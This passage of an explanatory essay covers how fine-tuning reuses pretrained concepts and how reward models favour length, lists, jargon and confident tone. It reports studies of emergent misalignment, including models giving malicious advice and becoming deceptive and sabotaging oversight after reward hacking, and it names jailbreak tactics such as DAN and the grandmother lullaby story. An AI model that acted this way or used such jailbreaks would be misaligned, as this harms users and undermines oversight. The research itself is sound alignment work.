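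Combining old skills in a new way partly reuses structure and partly builds it, because the connection between the skills is new. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) reports something similar at a larger scale. It finds that, across models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, reasoning fine-tuning changes how a model moves between internal states over a whole solution, not just how it chooses individual words. But transplanting these dynamics into base models helped them solve hard problems, which suggests that the base models already had parts the new organisation could use.

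### A malicious character from narrow data

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character. In 2025 researchers found that GPT-4o became broadly malicious after fine-tuning on coding requests answered with insecure code. This effect, called emergent misalignment, occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it at OpenAI with wrong advice about subjects including health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 questions in each field. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested ideas such as robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money. Training on correct advice had no such effect.

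Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. In its reasoning, it sometimes took on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". A reward provides far less information than a full example answer, so they suggest that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

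To find that representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for a sample of its pretraining data and compared how active its features were before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From 2.1 million features, they selected the 1,000 whose activity had increased most and tested the effect of adding each one to the original model. Ten had especially strong effects on misalignment, and the strongest of these represented a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed their bad behaviour.

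In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, 17 to 35 percent of the models' answers to test questions were misaligned. In a version of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned on good advice, adding one feature for a harmful persona raised the rate to 62 percent. This almost never happened with features chosen at random from those that had shifted most.

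To see what the features might represent, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activated them strongly, and found many stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning models on these documents did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The pairs may have worked because they trained the model to answer as a villain, though Vetter and colleagues could not separate this from the effect of machine-written phrasing. Most of the features that shifted furthest seemed unrelated to alignment, so the persona features are only part of what fine-tuning changed.

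Fine-tuning on different kinds of bad data seems to change models in similar ways. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight changes from different harmful datasets pointed in similar directions, and that interpolating between the weights of two misaligned models produced models that were also harmful. There would be little reason to expect this if each dataset had led the model to build its own detector, such as one for insecure code and another for bad medical advice. However, some of the similarity might come from how researchers make the datasets. Wang and colleagues explain the similar levels of misalignment from their various advice datasets this way.

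The model's state before fine-tuning also helps predict how it behaves afterwards. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations from before fine-tuning accounted for 22 to 52 percent of the variation across prompts in how aligned the fine-tuned model's answers were.

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence so far that fine-tuning reuses concepts as well as skills. A model could fit the insecure-code data by learning only to write insecure code. The examples don't mention robbing banks or ruling the world, so the broader misalignment must come largely from what the model already represents. But when Wang and colleagues trained a model that exploited flaws in the grading of real coding tasks, it became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned.

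### The thin-layer objection

A change that is easy to make may also be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment from insecure code by fine-tuning the model on about 200 benign examples. Good behaviour can be just as easy to undo. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice, the standard model became about as misaligned as a version without safety training. Safety training helped somewhat more in reinforcement learning, where o3-mini models without it became substantially more misaligned than those with it.

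Jérémy Andreoletti makes a broader version of this objection in a February 2026 essay, *jailbreaking is empirical evidence for inner misalignment*. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Andreoletti considers only clear cases, such as requests for instructions to make nerve agents. The rule against helping people cause obvious, serious harm is simple, appears throughout human text and gets a lot of attention in training. Andreoletti argues that if alignment by default works anywhere, it should work here. Yet models have complied when users translated a harmful request into Zulu, put it in the past tense or placed it inside a data file. Andreoletti concludes that the models learned narrow proxies for the rule, which produce refusals only on prompts like those used in training.

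A commenter objected that a language model can play many characters. On this view, a prompt that tells the model to play "DAN" ("Do Anything Now") replaces the usual assistant without changing the assistant's values. Other jailbreaks deceive the assistant, for example by claiming that the user's late grandmother used to sing a napalm recipe as a lullaby. An assistant that believes this story and helps is gullible, but it may still be trying to do the right thing. The commenter took the success of such stories as evidence that models have learned a moral system, because otherwise a moral excuse would make no difference.

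Andreoletti replied that the safety of the whole model is what matters. For alignment by default to work, developers would have to find it easy both to train an aligned character and to keep that character in control under pressure. The commenter agreed that the second condition mostly fails at present.

Jailbreaks are strong evidence that training a model to use a concept does not make it follow that concept everywhere, but they are much weaker evidence against the reuse of pretrained concepts. A model that represents a request as harmful and helps anyway has the concept, but the concept does not control its behaviour in every context. Training could cause such failures by linking refusal to the concept of harm only in prompts that resemble the training data, or by building a detector for the usual wording of harmful requests. Refusal rates alone can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers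 would have to find the model's representation of harm, check that it is still active during a jailbreak, and test whether it still affects the answer.

The evidence suggests that short fine-tuning, especially with reinforcement learning, tends to reuse pretrained structure rather than build new structure, while longer or staged training can add abilities that the base model did not show. The structure that training reused in these experiments included answer formatting, a habit of starting with "To" and a toxic persona, so reuse does not guarantee that training will settle on the concept its developers intended.

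## Which concept wins when several fit the same data?

When several pretrained concepts fit the same reward, training relies on each to a degree that depends on the concept's strength, how often it matches the labels, and how long training lasts. A small reward head illustrates this split.

### Dividing the credit

Suppose a head reads two concepts from a frozen network. The value concept has a feature strength of 1 and a rival has a strength of 3. Both match the label on every example, so for a positive example

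score = 1 × *w* (value) + 3 × *w* (rival)

The training target is a score of 1, and infinitely many pairs of weights produce it. A concept's credit is its weight times its strength, which is the part of the score that comes from that concept.

If the weights start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error ends at the pair of weights that fits the data with the smallest sum of squares. Those weights are 0.1 for the value concept and 0.3 for the rival, so the value concept contributes 0.1 and the rival contributes 0.9. The rival contributes nine times as much because its weight and its signal are both three times as large.

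Anguita and colleagues derived a penalty for some diagonal networks, (new weight)² ÷ |pretrained weight|, that gives the value concept more of the credit. If the pretrained weights are 1 for the value concept and 3 for the rival, the fit with the smallest penalty gives the rival 75 percent. The split differs because this penalty measures a concept's strength by its pretrained weight instead of its hidden signal. Each pretrained weight in these networks is the product of two roughly equal layers, so a pretrained weight of 3 means a hidden signal of only about √3, and credit is still proportional to the square of the hidden signal.

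An absolute-value penalty on the total weights doesn't determine how they are split between the two concepts. The main part of the penalty that Declèves and colleagues found doesn't either, because it is zero for both concepts if each keeps its sign, so smaller terms determine the split.

### When the concepts disagree

If the two concepts differ on 5 percent of examples, the value concept is always right, and there are equal numbers of positive and negative labels, the first step again moves each weight in proportion to strength × (2 × predictivity − 1). This is 1 for the value concept and 3 × 0.9 = 2.7 for the rival. Multiplying by strength again gives contributions of 1 and 8.1, so the rival accounts for 89 percent of the first step. The value concept would account for half only if the two differed on 44 percent of examples.

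Only the value concept fits every example, so enough training moves all the credit to it, but slowly. With squared error, the head gets the examples on which the concepts disagree wrong until it has trained about nine times as long as it needs to bring the other examples within 10 percent of their target. After 35 times as long, the rival concept still has a tenth of the credit. If the concepts disagree on only 0.5 percent of examples, the value concept takes about ten times longer to overtake its rival. A short fine-tuning run could easily stop before then, and an accuracy of 95 percent or more would make the result look good.

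Mistaken labels change what the model ends up learning as well as how fast it learns. Suppose the labels match the rival concept on one in five of the disputed examples, as they might if raters sometimes reward a pleasant falsehood. The best fit by squared error then gives the rival 20 percent of the total contribution, however long training lasts. With the log loss of an ordinary reward model, the rival can keep even more. If the labels are always right where the concepts agree, the sum of the two contributions keeps growing while the gap between them settles at ln 4, or about 1.4, so each concept's share drifts towards one half.

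### How a fitted example stops teaching

The log loss also favours whichever concept fits the data first, because an example's gradient shrinks as its margin grows. The margin is how far the score lies on the correct side, and the gradient with respect to the score has magnitude σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to 0.018 at a margin of 4. Once a rival concept has raised every example to a margin of 4, the value concept receives about a twenty-eighth of its initial gradient, even though it predicts the labels just as well as before.

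*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proved an early theorem about this effect, and Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues analysed it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). They trained a small network to separate two groups of points on a plane. When a narrow gap allowed the network to separate the groups by horizontal position alone, it did not use vertical position. When they shifted the points slightly to close the gap, it used both. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimiser did not make the network use vertical position when the gap was present.

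Pezeshki and colleagues also proved that, for two coupled features in the linear approximation of a network, strengthening the dominant feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They note that ignoring weak features can prevent overfitting. But it does harm when the dominant feature stops being reliable after training. To keep one feature from dominating so strongly, they penalise large outputs instead of large weights.

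Gradient starvation is worst when the competing concepts agree on every training example. When they disagree on an example, its gradient stays large for as long as the rival concept gets it wrong, so a few well-chosen examples of this kind can strengthen the value concept more than many examples that both concepts get right.

### Strength against predictivity

In the worked example, the rival leads early only because it is stronger, since it is the less accurate of the two. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested how far such a lead persists in trained networks. They generated data with two features, one matching the label 90 percent of the time and the other less often, and made the less accurate feature stronger by varying amounts, in some cases many times stronger. They then compared how much each network relied on that feature with how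 much the statistically best classifier would.

When the features were equally predictive, networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied more on the stronger one. With a large enough difference in strength, they did so even when the stronger feature was less predictive. In one setting, the network relied heavily on a feature that was right 85 percent of the time and was 64 times as strong as another that was right 90 percent of the time. Deeper networks were more biased toward the stronger feature.

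In Hermann and colleagues' experiments, linear networks showed little bias toward strong features. The features often disagreed, so a linear network had a single best fit, which did not depend on their strength. This does not contradict the worked example, which uses a linear head, because strength decides the outcome in a linear head only if the concepts never disagree or training stops early. Nonlinear networks trained on the same data still preferred strong features.

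For a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common nonlinear type, they derived an approximate rule. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

strength × μ

where μ measures how far apart the feature places the two classes, in standard deviations. A feature that is right 90 percent of the time has μ = 1.28, and one that is right 80 percent of the time has μ = 0.84. By this rule, the less accurate feature needs only about 1.5 times the strength to come out ahead. The rule gives the direction of the preference and not its size, and the proof relies on several approximations.

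The same pattern appeared in images. A ResNet-18 trained to sort pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square relied on the larger shape even when that shape's colour predicted the label less reliably. Another, trained to classify birds photographed against land or water, relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network more accurate on birds shown in the wrong setting. Networks pretrained on a large photograph collection also relied on the background.

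Outside such controlled data, it is harder to separate a feature's availability from its predictivity. One way to estimate availability is to observe how early in training the network learns the feature. But *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that availability measured during learning rose with the feature's correlation with the label, so this estimate partly measures predictivity too.

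### Predicting the winner from the pretrained model

Developers would like to know which concept will win before they train on the reward. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct attempt to predict this. It starts from a puzzle about BERT, an early language model from Google. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence implies another, BERT treated "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the sentences share all their words. Yet a probe could read who did what to whom from BERT's activations with over 90 percent accuracy, and this was a more reliable guide than shared words. In the training data, 10 percent of the examples with this kind of overlap had the opposite label.

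Lovering and colleagues suspected that word overlap was easier to extract. Probe accuracy is a poor measure of ease of extraction, because a probe can eventually reach high accuracy even on a feature that is hard to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, had proposed counting the bits needed to transmit a feature's labels, given the model's representations. The total is small if a classifier learns to detect the feature from a few examples. Lovering and colleagues let the whole model train during this measurement, so the result reflects both how strong the feature's signal already is and how quickly fine-tuning can use it.

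They built 20 small datasets of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In each dataset, a rule of grammar always predicted the label, and a planted cue, such as sentence length or a particular word, usually did too. They then varied the share of examples in which the cue appeared but the sentence was ungrammatical, and recorded how many of these counterexamples a model needed before it followed the rule almost perfectly.

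The easier the rule was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the rule was easier to extract than the cue, T5 used the rule even though the cue fitted the training data perfectly. The models could learn every rule when it was the only feature available, so the failures came from competition between features rather than an inability to learn the rule. Lovering and colleagues caution that they did not show that extractability causes the outcome. Showing this would require making a feature easier to extract and checking whether the model then used a different feature.

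Cruz, Pona and colleagues repeated the test with reinforcement learning in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023). They rewarded GPT-2 for continuing a film review positively if the prompt had the intended feature and negatively otherwise. In one task, the intended feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the rival feature was the word "review" in front of the rating. GPT-2 again tended to rely on the more extractable feature. Across three tasks with progressively harder intended features, the share of counterexamples needed in training for GPT-2 to earn a high reward on such prompts rose from 1 to 5 to 50 percent.

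Ease of extraction mattered for a policy in this experiment, although the Price equation suggests that a policy depends mainly on what it already writes. These results are consistent because GPT-2 could already write both kinds of review, so training only had to change which part of the prompt determined the kind it wrote. The experiment was small, and Cruz and colleagues left out runs in which training failed to produce a good policy.

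### Tests on newer models

These experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, but two papers from 2026 support the general mechanism. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* reports that transformers learn the easiest feature first, and that repeating harder examples makes them learn features at more even speeds and lowers their error on new text. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* finds that a bias towards simple features keeps networks from learning others, in language modelling as well as classification.

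*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (Mehri and Schütze, 2026) reports the largest test that measures representations before fine-tuning. It used 70 factual relations that models had already learned, such as which continent a place is in. Mehri and Schütze gave each answer an arbitrary label. If the label for "Europe" was "crab", for example, they fine-tuned a model to associate Paris with "crab", without mentioning continents, and then tested whether it chose "crab" for Munich.

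The better a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning, the better the new relation tended to generalise. The correlation was between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The model's ability to state the original fact correlated less strongly with generalisation, at 0.63 to 0.74. Mehri and Schütze call facts that a model can recall but not build on "inert". Similarly, a model that writes fluently about honesty could have a concept of honesty that fine-tuning makes little use of.

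Their probe was also somewhat sensitive to how strongly a feature was represented, because it could use only the 16 directions in which the activations varied most. A faint feature would score badly even if a less restricted probe could find it. But each new relation had one intended basis, with no alternative deliberately included, so the result predicts whether training will reuse a given piece of knowledge but not which of two competing pieces it will reuse.

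Concepts also compete in recent models, and one of them can be a whole character. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) explains emergent misalignment this way. Every example of insecure code pushes the model towards the same malicious persona, so these updates add up, while the updates for the many different coding flaws point in different directions and add up less. The model also assigns the persona a low probability, especially after safety training, and less probable data produce larger gradients.

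If this is right, a concept's advantage depends on how consistently it fits the data as well as how strong it is in the network. That could help the value concept too. In the original experiments on insecure code, training on the same code with an educational purpose did not make the model broadly misaligned, presumably because the examples then fit the concept of a teacher.

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested the account by fine-tuning a model once, taking the dominant direction of the weight change in each trained matrix, and fine-tuning again from the start with those directions blocked. In a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this removed all the measured misalignment and kept 98 percent of the performance on the task. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, misalignment fell about fivefold. But the method finds the dominant directions only after a first round of training,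 and a person still has to judge whether they are the unwanted ones.

Researchers have had some success predicting the effects of training beforehand, mostly by examining the data. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to predict whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would increase a given fault, such as sycophancy. In their best method, an AI system read the dataset and rated how strongly and how broadly it encouraged misbehaviour. This method scored 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking of the cases. Predictions based only on how often the model showed the fault before fine-tuning scored 0.41, worse than chance.

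Feature strength could still matter despite the weak result for prior behaviour, because a model can represent a concept strongly but seldom act on it. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) uses the model's internals to predict the effects of fine-tuning. It averages the model's representations of the training data, adds that average to the model's activations before fine-tuning, and observes how the answers change. In one test, the method predicted that a hidden behaviour would appear 23 percent of the time, and after fine-tuning it appeared 63 percent of the time. Screening the data by keywords or meaning had predicted no change.

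### Present is not enough

Wentworth's argument requires a network to represent human values simply enough for training to find them. The experiments on competing features add the condition that either the value concept is strong compared with every rival that fits the data, or training runs long enough, on enough correctly labelled examples that distinguish it from its rivals, to overcome the difference in strength.

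Strength in this sense depends on the training pairs as well as the network. If the two answers in most pairs are about equally honest but one is much longer, the signal for honesty will be weak even if the network has an excellent concept of it. Developers can therefore strengthen the value concept without changing pretraining by choosing pairs that differ sharply in honesty and little in anything else.

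None of these studies measured how strongly a pretrained model represents honesty and competing concepts, predicted which would guide its behaviour after training on a reward, and then checked the prediction. Lovering and colleagues did the equivalent for rules of grammar. Doing it for honesty would require examples that separate honesty from length and rater approval, and a test after training that removes each concept's direction in turn to see which the model uses.

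## Are length and formatting cheaper than quality in human preference rewards?

Researchers have studied answer length more closely than any other concept a reward model might learn in place of quality. Early reward models relied heavily on length, partly because people do prefer longer answers and partly because length was easier to learn than quality. Developers have since reduced this reliance, but a reward model without a length bias does not necessarily track quality.

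### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a score *R*, and the probability that a rater prefers the first of two answers is

P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = exp *R*(*x*, *y*₁) ÷ [exp *R*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *R*(*x*, *y*₂)]

This equals σ(*R*(*x*, *y*₁) − *R*(*x*, *y*₂)), the probability in the reward model's loss.

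The formula doesn't include a rater's reasons, so any feature that helps predict the choice can contribute to the score. If a reward model could use only length, and the longer answer won 55.7 percent of comparisons, the best fit would score the longer answer higher by ln(0.557 ÷ 0.443), or 0.23. For a feature that predicted 80 percent of choices on its own, the difference would be 1.39.

Even a small reward gap can change a policy greatly. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The policy that maximises this penalised reward multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*R*/β), then rescales. With β = 0.04, a gap of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 300. Real training usually stops well short of that optimum, but longer answers after training still don't prove that the reward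 model gave length too much weight.

### Why longer answers win

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 answers from 21 language models from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each one. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, the largest association among the twelve features they measured. Relevance to the prompt was associated with scores 3.7 points higher, lists and headings with scores 1.9 points higher, and refusal language with scores 2.1 points lower.

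People also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and answers with lists as more helpful. Readers may therefore treat length as a sign of quality. They will sometimes be right, and the median answer in this dataset had only 57 words, so a longer one may often have been more useful. However, none of the twelve features measured whether an answer was true. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning answers were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with safety ratings.

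Confident tone has a similar effect. Research that Chen and colleagues cite found that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models for the same bias by adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percent.

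### What reinforcement learning gained from length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning came from longer answers. They used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to open questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions (Stack), and machine-generated preferences between dialogue replies (RLCD). They grouped answers from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards within each bin. Any improvement within a bin must come almost entirely from something other than length.

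| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate when picking the longest of eight untrained answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

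The win rates compare each model's answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning, as judged by language models. The Stack model may have relied less on length because its answers were already close to the maximum allowed. The 2 percent for WebGPT is a rough estimate, since few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer together and raised the figure to 15 percent.

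For the length-only runs, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward for reaching a target length. These policies won about as often as those trained on the reward model. The last row of the table is evidence that this was not simply because the judges liked long answers. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length won more than half the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while the longest of eight answers sampled without this training averaged 141 tokens and did not win more than half the time. Without the KL penalty, about half of the trained policy's advantage disappeared. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to become more descriptive to write more. For these small models, rewarding length probably improved the answers somewhat.

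Length is also easy for a policy to optimize. As the Price equation implies, reinforcement learning can only strengthen traits that vary among a model's own answers. A model's answers to the same question nearly always differ in length, but they may all contain the same mistake.

### How little biased data it takes

Reward models can learn a preference for formatting from very few examples. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) started with about 71,600 comparisons from which they had removed every example containing bold text or lists. They then added a few pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, with the formatted answer marked as better. After training, they tested how often the reward model preferred the formatted answer in 200 new pairs of this kind.

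| Biased pairs added | Bold text preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% (about 100) | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% (about 250) | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% (about 500) | 88% | 77.5% |

These results are not very surprising, because the original data contained no formatting, so every example that could teach the model about bold text favoured it. Also, when two answers differ only in formatting, even a tiny bonus for bold text decides the comparison. An 88 percent win rate therefore shows that the preference is consistent, but not that it is large enough to outweigh a difference in quality.

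A policy can still exploit a small bonus. Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train Llama-3-8B-it, which already used a lot of bold text and lists. It used more of both after training with each reward model, including the one trained without biased pairs.

### Do raters like length, or do models overuse it?

A reward model that favours long answers may be fitting its raters' preferences correctly, or it may be giving length more weight than the ratings justify because length is easy to learn. Researchers have several ways to distinguish these explanations.

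One way to check whether a reward model overuses length is to compare its scores with the labels. In Singhal and colleagues' three datasets, always choosing the longer answer would match 56, 60 and 63 percent of the labels. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. These correlations don't establish overuse, because a correlation doesn't measure how much the score changes with length. A model that scored answers only by length could have a correlation of 1 and still give the longer answer a 56 percent chance of winning, which would match the labels in the first dataset.

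The reward models' confidence is better evidence. It was low on most training pairs. When it was high, the models usually scored the longer response higher, both when they were right and when they were wrong. A well-fitted model should rarely be confident based on a cue that is right only slightly more often than chance. Length seems to have influenced these models strongly because they had learned little else.

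Another test is to remove the advantage of length from the training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs of answers until, at each difference in length, raters had preferred the longer answer as often as the shorter one. If the reward model only reflects its raters' taste, this should eliminate the correlation between length and reward.

| After balancing | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
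| Correlation between length and reward | 0.72 → −0.13 | 0.55 → −0.09 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Accuracy on new comparisons | 61.5% → 52.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 80% → 73.1% |

The correlation with length disappeared on WebGPT and Stack but hardly changed on RLCD, where the reward model must have favoured longer answers for some reason other than their being preferred more often overall in the labels. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell almost to chance, so it had learned very little about quality. The best result was on Stack, where a policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than before reinforcement learning, and the judges preferred them to the ordinary policy's answers 57 percent of the time. We would expect this result if relying on length had kept the reward model from learning better features.

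Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested this more directly with five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and flattery. They had a language model rewrite answers to contain more of one feature, then rewrite them again to get a plain version for comparison. For each feature, they showed 100 pairs to people and to four reward models. The reward models disagreed with the majority of raters in about 40 percent of cases, and scored the version with more of the feature higher over 60 percent of the time. For lists, the figure was 89.5 percent.

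A high percentage need not mean that a model overuses a feature. If 55 percent of people slightly prefer lists, a perfectly fitted reward model will score the version with a list higher every time. But this cannot explain why a model and its raters would prefer opposite things. Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with the reward model's. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time.

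For lists, by contrast, the reward models' choices differed from people's in only about 15 percent of cases. In the training data, when only one of two answers had a list, raters chose that answer 65.5 percent of the time. The preference for lists therefore seems to come mostly from the raters.

A reward model can fit its training data and still overuse a feature such as jargon. Raters slightly favoured answers with jargon in the training data, but not when Bharadwaj and colleagues added jargon to an otherwise similar answer. Perhaps jargon usually came with real expertise in the training data, so the reward model learned to give higher scores partly for the jargon itself.

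Experts also respond to length. In Yang, Chen and colleagues' *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written when asked for excellent, good or intermediate work. They preferred the document meant to be better 67 percent of the time. The better documents also tended to be longer, so the researchers regenerated the weaker ones to reverse which was longer and asked returning lawyers to compare 300 such pairs. The researchers estimate that about 66 percent of the lawyers' original preference above chance was associated with length. They caution that preferring longer documents need not be a bias, because careful legal work often takes more words.

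Human taste therefore accounts for most of the preference for lists, while overuse accounts for much of the preference for jargon and vague claims. Both contribute to the preference for length. None of these experiments compared how strongly the pretrained network represented length and quality, so the evidence that length was easier for gradient descent to use than quality is indirect.

### Reward models and leaderboards since 2025

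The figures from 2023 and 2024 no longer describe the best reward models. Developers now curate comparisons to remove the advantage of length, and the newer models that Fein and colleagues found to penalise padding sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a padded correct one. A model that penalises padding in mathematics can still give higher scores to longer answers in general, perhaps because those answers contain more information. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, the correlation between length and score was 0.61 for an older model and 0.27 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the top model on the leaderboard at the time.

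*PIKA* (2025) reports a similarly modest effect in a set of 5,000 prompts with five answers each. Its reward model ranked the longest answer first for 30.8 percent of prompts, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance, and length correlated with score at 0.31.

Leaderboards have also changed. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by having users vote between two answers, and it fits the votes with the Bradley–Terry formula. In August 2024 it introduced style control, which adds terms for differences in style:

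P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + Σ coefficient × style difference)

Arena initially controlled for answer length and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists. Its regression estimates model strength and the effects of style together, so a model no longer moves up the ranking just because its answers are long. In the first results from LMSYS (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for emotional tone and emoji. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. The coefficient for length was about 0.24, eight times that for headers.

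Other evaluations have also adopted style control. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes controls for length, formatting and loading time, and *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) uses a version built into the Arena-Hard-v2 benchmark. But style control changes only how the leaderboard counts votes, so a reward model trained on the same votes must still be corrected separately.

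### Does subtracting length leave quality?

These corrections suggest a defense of the claim that reusing a pretrained concept is the easiest way to fit a reward. If researchers can measure length, they can subtract its effect or balance the data, and training should then rely on quality. The best support comes from Stack, where the policy improved after balancing.

Other results are positive but small. Fein and colleagues removed the length direction from five reward models and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to the same prompt. The average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and accuracy on school mathematics rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) found that reweighting the training pairs by length alone raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench.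 Removing length therefore preserves most of what the models have learned about quality but adds little to it.

One difficulty is that length and quality often go together. Suppose the correlation between them is 0.5, with both measured in standard deviations, and a reward model scores quality perfectly. A regression of the scores on length will find a slope of 0.5. Subtracting this leaves

corrected score = quality − 0.5 × length

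The correction now gives the longer of two equally good answers a lower score, which introduces a bias into a model that had none. To avoid this, researchers would need a separate measure of quality, which is what they wanted the reward model to provide. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) acknowledges that the right correlation between length and human preference may not be zero.

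Retraining can overcorrect too. Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples in which the rejected answer had more of an unwanted feature. Disagreement with human raters across the five features fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, most for vagueness and jargon. But for lists, where the reward models had already agreed with raters fairly well, disagreement rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent.

Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with the Skywork reward model, subtracting a penalty for each token in some runs:

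| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy and flattery did not change. Without the length penalty, confidence and factual accuracy did not change during training either, so the penalty caused the decline. Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as optimisation moving from length to confident tone. Part of the effect may be more direct, because hedges add words and the penalty discourages them. Under either explanation, penalising length did not make the policy pursue quality.

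A reward model can also pass the usual tests after a correction that makes its policies worse. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published method that adjusts scores for length across a whole dataset. The method reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score across all prompts from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four newest reward models now penalised length, three of them more strongly than their original bias for or against it. One model became 3.6 points less accurate at choosing the best of several mathematics answers.

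They also prove that this problem is general. On a fixed set of test answers, a correction that works can produce the same results as one that shifts the bias to another feature or one that overshoots, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The trained policy writes different answers from those in the test, and the corrected reward may behave differently on them. Researchers therefore have to use the corrected reward to train a policy or select answers, then measure the quality and other features of the resulting answers. None of the 30 published methods that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed had all this evidence.

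### Rivals nobody has named

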